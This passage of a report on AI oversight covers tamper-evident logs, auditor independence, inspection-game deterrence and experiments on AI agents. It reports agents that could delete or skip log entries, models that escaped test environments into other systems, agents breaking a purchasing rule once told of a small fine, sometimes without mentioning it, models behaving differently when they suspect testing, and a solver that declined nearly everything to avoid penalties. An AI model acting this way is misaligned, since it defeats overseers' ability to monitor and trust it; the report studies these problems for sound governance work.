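| The developer's servers | Users' requests and the model's answers | The developer |
| A customer's own application | Instructions to an AI agent and the tools it used | The customer, or an agent with access to the machine |
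| An outside service the agent uses, such as a bank | Actions that reached the service | The service's operator |
| The data centre | Chips, hours and electricity used | The data centre's operator |

Comparing records kept by different parties can reveal missing entries. If a bank's log shows 500 payments by an agent and the customer's log shows 497, three entries are missing from the customer's log. The comparison fails if the bank and the customer are working together, or if the agent used a service whose records no investigator thinks to request.

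An AI agent can also leave things out of the log. Agents often run with the permissions of the person who started them, which may include access to the log files. An agent with that access could stop the recording program, delete entries before they leave the machine, or write a script that acts after the recording ends. Cryptography can't protect entries made after an intruder takes over the logging machine, because the intruder controls what goes into them and can use the signing key. It can protect earlier entries if the machine has already sent a root elsewhere. If the machine sends one every minute, the agent can rewrite at most the last minute of entries without detection.

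Developers can make logs more reliable by putting the logging software between the agent and its tools, on a machine the agent can't control, so that it records each command before passing it on. This captures only commands sent through routes the developers know about, and models have found others. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. A log that covered only the intended tools could miss most of what a model did once it was outside.

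The best protection against omission is to require a log entry before an action can go through. For example, a bank could refuse an agent's payment unless it came with a signed receipt from an independent log, so the agent's owner couldn't make the payment without logging it.

### What Certificate Transparency caught and missed

Web browsers already enforce a rule like this. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, that vouches for the site's identity. Any authority a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority puts every site at risk. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that this attack led to Certificate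 Transparency, a system of public, tamper-evident logs run by several independent organisations.

Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed timestamps from at least two of these logs. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it has to submit the certificate to public logs before those browsers will accept it. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they didn't request. In September 2015, Symantec, then a large certificate authority, issued a certificate for google.com during internal testing, without a request from Google. Google found it within days, and Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

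A similar mistake took far longer to discover when nobody was monitoring the logs properly. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that helps millions of devices find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission, which Fina said were for internal testing. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

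Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates some of the logs and runs a monitoring service that alerts customers to wrongly issued certificates. But the service didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare also had too many certificates of its own to review by hand and hadn't built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its domains.

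Outsiders reported the problem instead. Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then misclassified two reports sent to its vulnerability programme, and began investigating on 3 September after its team saw a message on a public mailing list. Zhang (2025) wrote in *Incident Report* the same day that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina revoked them on 4 September.

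Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, though it could not have detected some kinds of interception. It also calls the discovery lucky. Unlike browsers, most software that looks up internet addresses doesn't require proof that a certificate was logged, so some devices would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had left them out of the logs. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, while Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not.

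The noise problem is fairly easy to solve for certificates. If a company obtains 1,000 a day, a person spending a minute on each would need almost 17 hours to review a day's worth. Software can compare every new certificate with the company's list of requests and pass on only the mismatches. AI logs are harder to filter because no developer has a list of every legitimate conversation.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

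Someone who reads the records carefully may still report them dishonestly. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where high-polluting plants have had to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, and could lose that certification for inaccurate reports, but the plants chose and paid them.

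Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned half the plants to a group with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor picked at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
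- An independent agency rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning.
- From the start of the second year, auditors knew that their pay would depend on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than very clean results would have. The new system cut the rate of false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also polluted less under the new system.

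Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Rechecks may have mattered a great deal. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them rechecked. Higher fees may also have helped. Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a full set of measurements would have cost at most plants, and some auditors had evidently skipped measurements.

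The state regulator believed the old reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality. When audits are unreliable, people may stop reading them, which gives auditors even less reason to do them well.

### The auditors promised to the White House

Six AI companies are about to hire auditors on terms much like Gujarat's old ones. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed under SpaceX in later reports) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

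Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the technical controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

People who sell audits have criticised the arrangement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a technology auditor, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers' firms could gain business from stricter rules, but the prices in Gujarat suggest that undercutting is a real danger.

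More than 100 researchers and other signatories have proposed conditions for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says AI companies shouldn't own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators should have full editorial control. It also rules out pay that depends on the findings, which is useful but wouldn't by itself stop a company from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year. Plants in Gujarat could influence their auditors in the same way without offering a bonus for a clean report.

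In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. A central pool like Gujarat's is an obvious option, and six companies could easily afford it.

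Random assignment and rechecks would be harder to copy for AI. There are far fewer qualified auditors for frontier AI than for factory chimneys, and some have other ties to the companies. In Gujarat, the second agency measured the same pollutant in the same place, usually within a couple of weeks. An AI developer may have changed its model by then. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A fair recheck would require the developer to keep a copy of the version the first auditor tested. A hash of that copy in a tamper-evident log would let the second auditor confirm that they were testing the same version.

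Even an honest auditor can miss what the company doesn't disclose. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now and recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for the whole industry. The auditors hired by 31 December will probably be unable to prove that a company left nothing out. They can at least keep a signed root from each visit and ask for a consistency proof at the next, which would prevent the company from rewriting its records between visits.

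The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

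The Act's logging rules don't specifically require tamper evidence, and the company under inspection keeps the records. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, since the first unauthorized certificate for 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed for about 18 months.

### When old signatures stop being proof

A signed root is good evidence only while nobody can forge the operator's signature. Someone who could forge it could invent a history, calculate its root, and claim that the operator had signed it years earlier. A dishonest operator could also disown a genuine root by claiming it was forged.

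This concern became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, and said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

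The US National Security Agency had called for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption three days earlier. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the episode made the ability to switch algorithms a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single algorithm. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, identify the older signature algorithms that quantum computers threaten and the new ones that should replace them.

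Operators can preserve old records by signing them again with a new algorithm. In a Merkle tree, one new signature on the latest root covers the whole log, because that root depends on every earlier entry. The operator has to add this signature before anyone can forge the old one. After that, nobody could tell from a new signature which of two competing histories was genuine. Independent witnesses should also sign, after checking the root against the ones they already hold. Otherwise the operator could alter the log and sign the altered version.

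Re-signing is enough only if the hash function is still secure. If someone could find two entries with the same hash, they could swap one for the other without changing the root, so the operator would have to rebuild the tree with a stronger hash function before signing it. A chip with its signature algorithm built into its circuits can't switch to a new one. Once someone can forge the chip's signatures, its new statements will be unreliable, but a log elsewhere can preserve the earlier ones if the log's operator re-signs them before then.

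## Whether the risk of being caught deters

A log that nobody can alter prevents violations only if violators fear what an inspector will find in it. The Becker condition compares a violator's gain with the penalty and the probability of detection, and treats that probability as fixed. But inspectors decide how often to check, and they may check less when they expect to find nothing. Studies of people and firms suggest that a high and visible chance of detection reduces violations, though rarely to zero, and that a harsher penalty alone has much less effect. AI agents also respond to information about fines, but some break a rule more often after reading that the fine for breaking it is small.

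### The inspection game

Suppose a regulator can inspect an AI company for an undeclared training run. An inspection costs the regulator 2. An undetected run gains the company 10 and causes 20 in harm. An inspection during the run stops it before it causes any harm, and the company forfeits the gain and pays a penalty of 5.

| | Company complies | Company violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −2, company 0 | Regulator −2, company −5 |
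| Regulator doesn't inspect | Regulator 0, company 0 | Regulator −20, company +10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the company always complied, the regulator would save money by never inspecting. The company would then start the run, the regulator would go back to inspecting, and the company would go back to complying. The only stable outcome, called a mixed equilibrium, is for each side to choose at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

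By the Becker condition, the company is indifferent between violating and complying when the chance of inspection is 10/(10 + 5), or 2/3. If the company violates with probability v, the regulator always loses 2 by inspecting and loses 20v on average by not inspecting. These losses are equal when v = 2/20, or 10%.

The company's payoffs therefore determine how often the regulator inspects, and the regulator's payoffs determine how often the company violates. If lawmakers raise the penalty from 5 to 40, the inspection rate falls from 67% to 20%, but the violation rate stays at 10%. The chance of an undetected violation therefore rises from 3.3% to 8%, and the extra harm cancels out everything the regulator saves on inspections.

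In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) calls treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy." Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, but a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the police that way, because they respond to how people drive. According to Tsebelis, writers on regulation and economic sanctions have made the same mistake.

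More encouragingly for tamper evidence, the violation rate in the game falls from 10% to 5% if a better seal cuts the cost of an inspection from 2 to 1.

Real people don't behave exactly as the game predicts. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, divided 196 participants into "inspectees", who could steal money from one another, and inspectors, who could pay to catch them. When the punishment was higher, inspectors checked less, as the game predicts, but theft also fell, which it doesn't predict. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gave inspectors a stronger incentive to check in an experiment with 200 people. Theft fell, as predicted, but inspections increased, where the game predicts no change. So each side reacted to its own payoffs as well as to the other side. Participants in the first experiment also learned slowly, so a higher fine may work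 for a while before inspectors relax.

### Committing to an inspection rate

The regulator can avoid the equilibrium by committing to an inspection rate in advance. The survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this inspector leadership.

In the example, suppose the regulator commits to inspecting slightly more than two-thirds of the time. The company would now lose money on average by violating, so it complies. The regulator's average cost falls from 2 to about 1.33, all of it spent on inspections. The size of the penalty matters again. With a penalty of 40, the regulator needs to inspect only slightly more than 20% of the time, and its average cost falls to about 0.4.

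A regulator's promise to inspect is hard to keep. Once the company complies, each inspection looks like a waste of money, and a regulator with a tight budget will want to skip some. If the company expects that, the promise doesn't deter it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel" or similar device to decide whether to inspect, with a probability others can verify.

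Software can select what to inspect at random. A treaty body could publish a program that converts a public lottery draw into a list of chips to inspect, so that everyone could see if inspectors skipped one. A developer's monitoring software can check every conversation, and it will be as thorough after 10,000 harmless ones as it was at the start. Once the software exists, each further check costs little, so the developer has less reason to stop. Software therefore makes a commitment to check more credible, but not a commitment to follow up, because a person usually has to investigate what it flags.

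Announcing the rate can also backfire. If the regulator can inspect only half the time, a company that knows this expects to gain 2.5 from a violation (10 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5). The regulator would do better to keep the rate secret if companies assume that it inspects more often.

Violators may also be able to count inspections. In von Stengel's model, an inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods, and the violator sees each visit. The best chance of inspecting in the current period is

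p = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ C(n, i) · bᵐ⁻ⁱ.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and b is the penalty divided by the violator's gain. With three inspections in twelve months and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector should inspect in the first month with probability 67/299, or about 22%. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the violator complies while any inspections remain and violates once they run out. A violator who wants to commit a single violation gets that opportunity about 55% of the time (165/299).

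This model assumes that inspectors catch a violation only if they visit while it is happening. With a tamper-evident seal or log, an inspection in December can uncover a violation from January. The inspector can then save one visit for the end of the year, and the violator gains much less by counting visits.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

Most research on deterrence outside the laboratory concerns ordinary crime. In *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice summarised an influential 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. The summary's first point is that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". By Becker's reasoning, an offender who cares only about the average outcome should respond equally whether the chance of being caught or the punishment is doubled.

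These effects are hard to measure because crime and punishment influence each other. A state with high crime may respond with longer sentences, which can make harsh punishment look as if it causes crime. Prison also stops people from offending while they are inside, whether or not it deters anyone else. In *Deterrence*, a later chapter that builds on the 2013 review, Nagin sets aside most of the older studies for such reasons and finds five convincing.

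In a randomised trial in which courts tried to collect overdue fines, the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, strongly encouraged people to pay. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. In a study of that law, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of something less serious.

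The other three studies found no deterrent effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, made no apparent difference, and neither did reaching the age when cases move from juvenile to adult court. In one study of that change, young men put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached that age, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

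Nagin concludes that longer sentences have diminishing returns. The prospect of a few weeks in jail can change behaviour, while adding years to an already long sentence does little. Evidence from the collection of fines also shows that a certain consequence must be unpleasant to deter people, though it need not be drastic.

He also argues that the certainty that matters is the certainty of apprehension. People can lose their job or their family's respect after an arrest, even if a court never convicts them. This suggests that publicity about a violation could deter AI companies even when the fine is small. An anonymous user with no reputation at stake has less reason to worry.

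Economists reach a similar but more cautious conclusion. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, call the evidence for deterrence mixed. They find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. The inspection game could explain part of the weaker evidence on severity, if the authorities enforce a law less once its penalties rise, but so could diminishing returns.

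The findings on police give less support to seals and logs than to safeguards that violators notice in advance, such as identity checks and announced inspections. As Nagin points out, police can deter by standing where somebody was about to commit a crime. A seal or log usually reveals a violation afterwards and isn't visible when the person decides whether to commit it.

### Announced audits and outside records

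An AI regulator's work would resemble auditing more than policing. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. According to *Controlling Corruption*, a summary of the research, each project normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Village teams received their funds in three instalments and had to account for the money at an open meeting before they got the second and third. Corruption still took more than 20% of reported budgets.

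In about half the villages, Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100% and told the people running the project in advance. Independent engineers then estimated the prices and quantities of everything that went into each road, and Olken compared their estimates with the village's reported spending. This gave him a measure of theft that didn't depend on the auditors finding it.

The announced audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, enough to justify their cost, even though many people considered the auditing agencies corrupt too. But if more than 20% of the budget was going missing before, over half of the loss remained. One likely reason is that a guaranteed audit doesn't guarantee detection, let alone a penalty. Olken raised the chance of inspection to 1, but the detection probability in the Becker condition may have stayed well below that.

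He also encouraged villagers to take part in monitoring, which had little effect on average. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that this reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials. Workers notice when they aren't paid, but a road with too little gravel has no particular victim. Some AI violations also have a particular victim with a reason to investigate, such as a company whose model a rival has copied. But nobody outside a data centre is likely to notice an undeclared training run.

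A tax experiment in Denmark shows how much outside records can add to deterrence. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven and colleagues worked with the tax authority, which audited a random half of a large sample of taxpayers and the next year sent some of the taxpayers letters threatening an audit. People evaded almost no tax on income that an employer or bank had already reported to the authority, but a good deal on income that only they reported. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on income reported by employers and banks, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

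This strongly supports using records that the suspected violator doesn't write. If a company rents chips from a cloud provider that reports to the regulator, it is like an employee whose salary the tax office already knows. A company with its own data centre is more like a self-employed person, and keeping it honest requires audits or protected hardware. Like other outside records, the cloud provider's reports work only if the provider is independent of its customer.

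### Warnings to computer intruders

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), by the criminologist David Maimon and colleagues, reports two experiments that used computers set up for intruders to attack. Some of the computers displayed a warning once an intruder had broken in, and the rest didn't.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
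| Target computers | 86 | 502 |
| Intrusions | 1,058 | 3,768 |
| Intrusions per computer, on average | 12.3 | 7.5 |

The warning made intrusions significantly shorter, but it didn't make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders keep offending but limit what they do to lower the risk of being caught. The warning had less effect on the length of repeat visits to computers with fast internet connections, which may be more valuable to intruders.

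A shorter visit could mean less damage, because the intruder has less time to look around or copy files, but time spent on a computer doesn't measure harm. An intruder who knows what to look for can take it in seconds, and one who feels watched may work faster. The target computers were also decoys that held nothing of value. For a chatbot, a notice that the developer keeps logs might lead some users to ask for less, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to keep them away.

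A warning also works differently from evidence of enforcement. The banner told intruders about a risk, but they may not have believed it. In the Tularosa experiment, a warning about deception had no clear effect on professional red-teamers when there were no decoys, but those who were warned and also faced real decoys made less progress. Warnings are probably most useful when violators have another reason to believe them.

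### When violators can hide the evidence

People who fear being caught breaking a rule can either stop or hide the signs. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models this choice for people who write with AI. Schools and academic conferences use software to detect AI-written text, often in the hope of discouraging it.

In the model, a writer decides what fraction α of the work to give to the AI, and then how much to edit the result. A detector flags the text if it contains more than a certain amount of some trait, such as the overuse of "delve". The writer wants to maximise

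Q − β · F − γ(1 − α) − C,

where Q is the quality of the final text, β is the penalty for being flagged, F is 1 if the detector flags the text and 0 otherwise, γ is the extra cost of writing everything by hand, and C is the cost of editing.

The researchers prove that a detector can lead some people to use AI more, however severe the penalty. Suppose a student can either write an essay or have an AI write it. The AI's essay would be worse, partly because of its verbal habits. The student shares some of those habits, so the detector would also flag the student's own essay unless the student edited it.

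| | Written by hand | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | Quality 10 − writing 5 = 5 | Quality 4 |
| Detector, so the student edits the text | Quality 10.5 − writing 5 − editing 3 = 2.5 | Quality 7 − editing 4 = 3 |

The student would write by hand if there were no detector. Because of the detector, the student has to edit the text whether it was written by hand or by the AI, and editing removes much of what was wrong with the AI version, so using the AI becomes the better choice. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the student never incurs it.

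Jagadeesan and colleagues also identify three conditions under which a detector can't increase anyone's use of AI. One is that people can't edit away the trait it detects, so they can avoid a flag only by relying less on AI. Another is that the trait improves the text, so removing it makes the text worse. The third concerns how much harder editing becomes as the amount of the trait increases. Even in these cases, detection may leave a person's use of AI unchanged, and it can lower the quality of writing by discouraging people from using AI where it would help.

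In the model, a detector always either reduces the trait it looks for or leaves it unchanged. The study looked for a matching pattern in the abstracts of computer science papers from 2013 to 2025, sampling 3,000 a month. It examined the 100 words whose use had changed most in each of nine three-year periods. Far more stylistic words rose and then fell in use between 2022 and 2025 than in any earlier period. Writers may have learned to avoid words that readers associate with AI. But newer language models may also use those words less, so the pattern can't show that detection caused the decline.

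This applies to canaries, fingerprints and seals as well as to essays. A violator who can easily remove the sign that an inspector looks for is less likely to be caught, and raising the penalty doesn't change that. A fall in detected violations then doesn't show that violations have become rarer. Inspectors can check with a second method that violators don't know about, much as Olken's engineers measured the roads instead of relying on the auditors.

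### Companies, individual users and states

The findings on audits should carry over best to companies. An AI company has an address and property and expects to be in business next year, like the people behind the Indonesian road projects and the Gujarat factories that polluted less once their auditors became more honest. A regulator can announce an inspection rate, and the company's lawyers will take note of it. But most of the studies concern repeated, fairly small gains, such as those from unpaid taxes or missing gravel. A company that expects to overtake every rival with one secret training run might accept a risk that a road builder would not. A penalty on the company may also not affect the manager who ordered the violation, especially one who has moved to another firm by the time inspectors discover it.

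The criminological evidence is more relevant to individual users, and it mainly supports putting effort into catching violators before lengthening bans or sentences. Deterrence depends on users believing that their actions will be traced to them. The studies measure average changes in behaviour across many potential offenders, so they provide little evidence about the few people who would accept any punishment. The average can improve a great deal without any of those people changing their minds.

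Deterrence is hardest to test among states, because there are few of them and nobody can assign treaties at random. The evidence is mostly theoretical. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each decide whether to pause or advance an AI programme. Both would rather pause together than advance together, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance.

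No court imposes a penalty in this game. What a government risks is the other's response. If only one of them advances, monitors discover it at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, and a finding is useful only if it comes within a response window of w months. The chance of that is

1 − e^(−mw),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Suppose that pausing together is worth 6 to each government, a race is worth 2, and an advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 10. If a timely finding always turns a secret advance into a race, pausing is better when the chance of such a finding is above (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 50%. With a window of four months, this takes an average of about one finding every six months. With a window of one month, it takes about two findings every three months.

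Under the same payoffs, cooperation is worth 4 more to each government than a race, so neither would accept inspections whose drawbacks, including any secrets revealed, outweighed that gain. The model assumes that findings are truthful and that both sides see them. A real government could dispute the evidence or decide that responding is too dangerous, and its rival would take that into account when deciding whether to cheat.

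### AI agents that read about fines

An AI agent can break a rule without being asked to. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested whether information about enforcement affects whether agents do this. They had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat workspace. The assistant's instructions told it to keep costs down and mentioned an environmental rule that purchases over $1,000 must come from certified suppliers. An employee then asked it to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400.

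In some versions, the instructions also described the fine and the likelihood of an audit. They gave the likelihood only in words, such as "unlikely but possible", and the researchers assigned rough probabilities to these for their own analysis. By their estimate, the small fine would cost the company $480 on average and the large one $5,760. Breaking the rule would save the company $1,920 under the small fine and lose it $3,360 under the large one.

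With a clear command and no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the small fine had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Complied, no fine mentioned | Complied, small and unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% |
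| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |

Gemini returned to 100% compliance when the fine was large and an audit likely. This is how Becker's offender would behave, since he compares the savings with the expected fine. But Gemini also obeyed the rule every time when it carried no penalty, which Becker's offender would not do. Mentioning a small fine seems to have led Gemini to treat the fine as the price of breaking the rule, rather than treating the rule as an obligation.

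People sometimes react in a similar way. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study in which more parents collected their children late after day-care centres began fining them for it. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, participants who could steal from one another stole more as the punishment became stronger or more likely, except at very high levels. In the study, the threat deterred selfish participants, as Becker would expect, but backfired on fair-minded ones.

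Each combination of model and condition had at most 25 usable trials, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Gemini's collapse in compliance is far too large to be chance, but small differences between models may not be real. The size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit rose together, so the experiment can't show which restored compliance. It is therefore still unclear whether the certainty or the severity of punishment does more to deter AI agents.

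How the instructions described the rule mattered as much as the fine. When they merely stated that a regulation existed, Grok complied 60% of the time without a fine and 8% with the small one. News that another company's agent had been fined raised this to 92%. Enforcement that an agent can see may therefore be more effective than a description of the penalty. But with the same neutral wording and small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. A strict instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, restored 100% compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

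The company would have paid the fine in these experiments, so the models had no personal stake like that of a person who faces jail. The models' choices reflected their employer's costs rather than a fear of being caught themselves. The practical lesson for a business that uses such an agent is to state the rule as a command and leave out a weak penalty. A regulator can still fine the business, which chose the model and wrote the instructions.

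The agents were also fairly open about their violations. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent's explanation mentioned the rule it was about to break, so anyone who read it could have spotted the violation. In the other 4%, the explanation cited only price, quality or delivery. Mistral Small was among the most compliant models but had the highest share of these silent violations, at 7.4%. The experiment gave the agents little reason to hide violations from their employer, and an agent that wanted to would presumably leave out the rule more often.

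Punishment from other players has also had little effect on AI agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and AI agents in a game where players contribute tokens to a group and, in one version, can punish one another. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens but lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. The agents also showed almost no tendency to punish more after being punished, which suggests that they weren't responding to one another's behaviour as people do. These were fairly small models, and stronger ones may behave differently.

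Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how they will behave when they think nobody is watching.

Developers can make penalties affect a model more directly by applying them in training. A penalty then changes the weights to make the behaviour less likely, whether or not the model has anything like fear. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the inspection game to design this kind of training. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a closer check. Training rewards the auditor for catching bad answers and penalises it for each check and for false alarms.

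In the mixed equilibrium, the chance that the solver behaves well is

(r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp),

where r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, r_audit is the cost of a check, and r_fp is the cost of a false alarm. The solver's own penalty doesn't appear, just as the fine didn't affect the company's violation rate in the opening example. If the three values are 10, 1 and 2, the solver behaves well 75% of the time. If false alarms cost the auditor nothing, the figure rises to 90%. Doubling the gap between the solver's reward and its penalty would only halve the auditor's rate of checking.

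This equilibrium is also unstable in training, because the two models keep adjusting to each other and may never settle. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a third program to change the rewards during training. It tries different sets of rewards and favours those that produce the results the developer wants. This is meant to keep the auditor checking the solver's work after the solver has improved.

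The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and programming problems. The method produced 52% fewer hallucinations (wrong answers that the solver offered as correct) than the best alternative tested. On a separate programming test, it produced 32% fewer than training with a fixed reward for right and wrong answers. A solver trained without an auditor learned to avoid penalties by declining to answer almost everything. Programming suits this approach because running the code shows whether it works. Developers have no comparable test for whether a model is hiding something, so an auditor trained to look for that would have to learn from much less reliable feedback.

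## Whether detection comes in time and leads to action

Violators who expect inspectors to catch them may still go ahead if they think detection will come too late or no one will act on it. Detection can stop a violation that takes months and limit one that continues for weeks, but it can't undo one that is over in minutes. Nuclear inspectors have caught a violator that governments then failed to stop, and AI companies have banned violators who came back within days.

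### Three delays and a deadline

An inspector has to notice that something is wrong, work out who is responsible, and get somebody to act. The response is in time if

t_notice + t_attribute + t_act < t_harm,

where t_harm is how long the violation takes to do its harm. Better sensors mainly shorten the first delay.

Suppose a state begins a secret training run that will last 180 days. Inspectors notice signs of it after 45 days and need another 30 to confirm whose run it is, and governments take 60 more to agree on a response and carry it out. This takes 135 days in total, so they can stop the run 45 days before it ends. If governments take 120 days instead of 60, the state finishes its model 15 days before they act. The state could also use twice as many chips, which might shorten the run to 90 days, and then even the 135-day response would come too late. Sampling chips would still expose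 such a run, but much of that checking happens after training, when the state may already have copied the model.

Banning a fraud campaign sooner protects more people, but even a late ban helps because the campaign would otherwise keep reaching new victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Claude played over 4,700 fake people on the apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks, or nearly 1,800 a day on average. The fraud was hard to notice because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. The studio also gave different jobs to different companies' models, so no single developer could see the whole operation.

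A chatbot gives a dangerous answer in seconds, long before anyone reads the log. Investigators can still prevent harm if they act before the violator uses the answer. If using it takes months of laboratory work, the police may have time to intervene. Computer crime leaves much less time. One intruder in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

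A thief can copy a model's weights in minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from those servers to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes about nine days. The limit gives someone more time to respond to an alarm, though it doesn't make theft impossible.

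### The deadlines nuclear inspectors use

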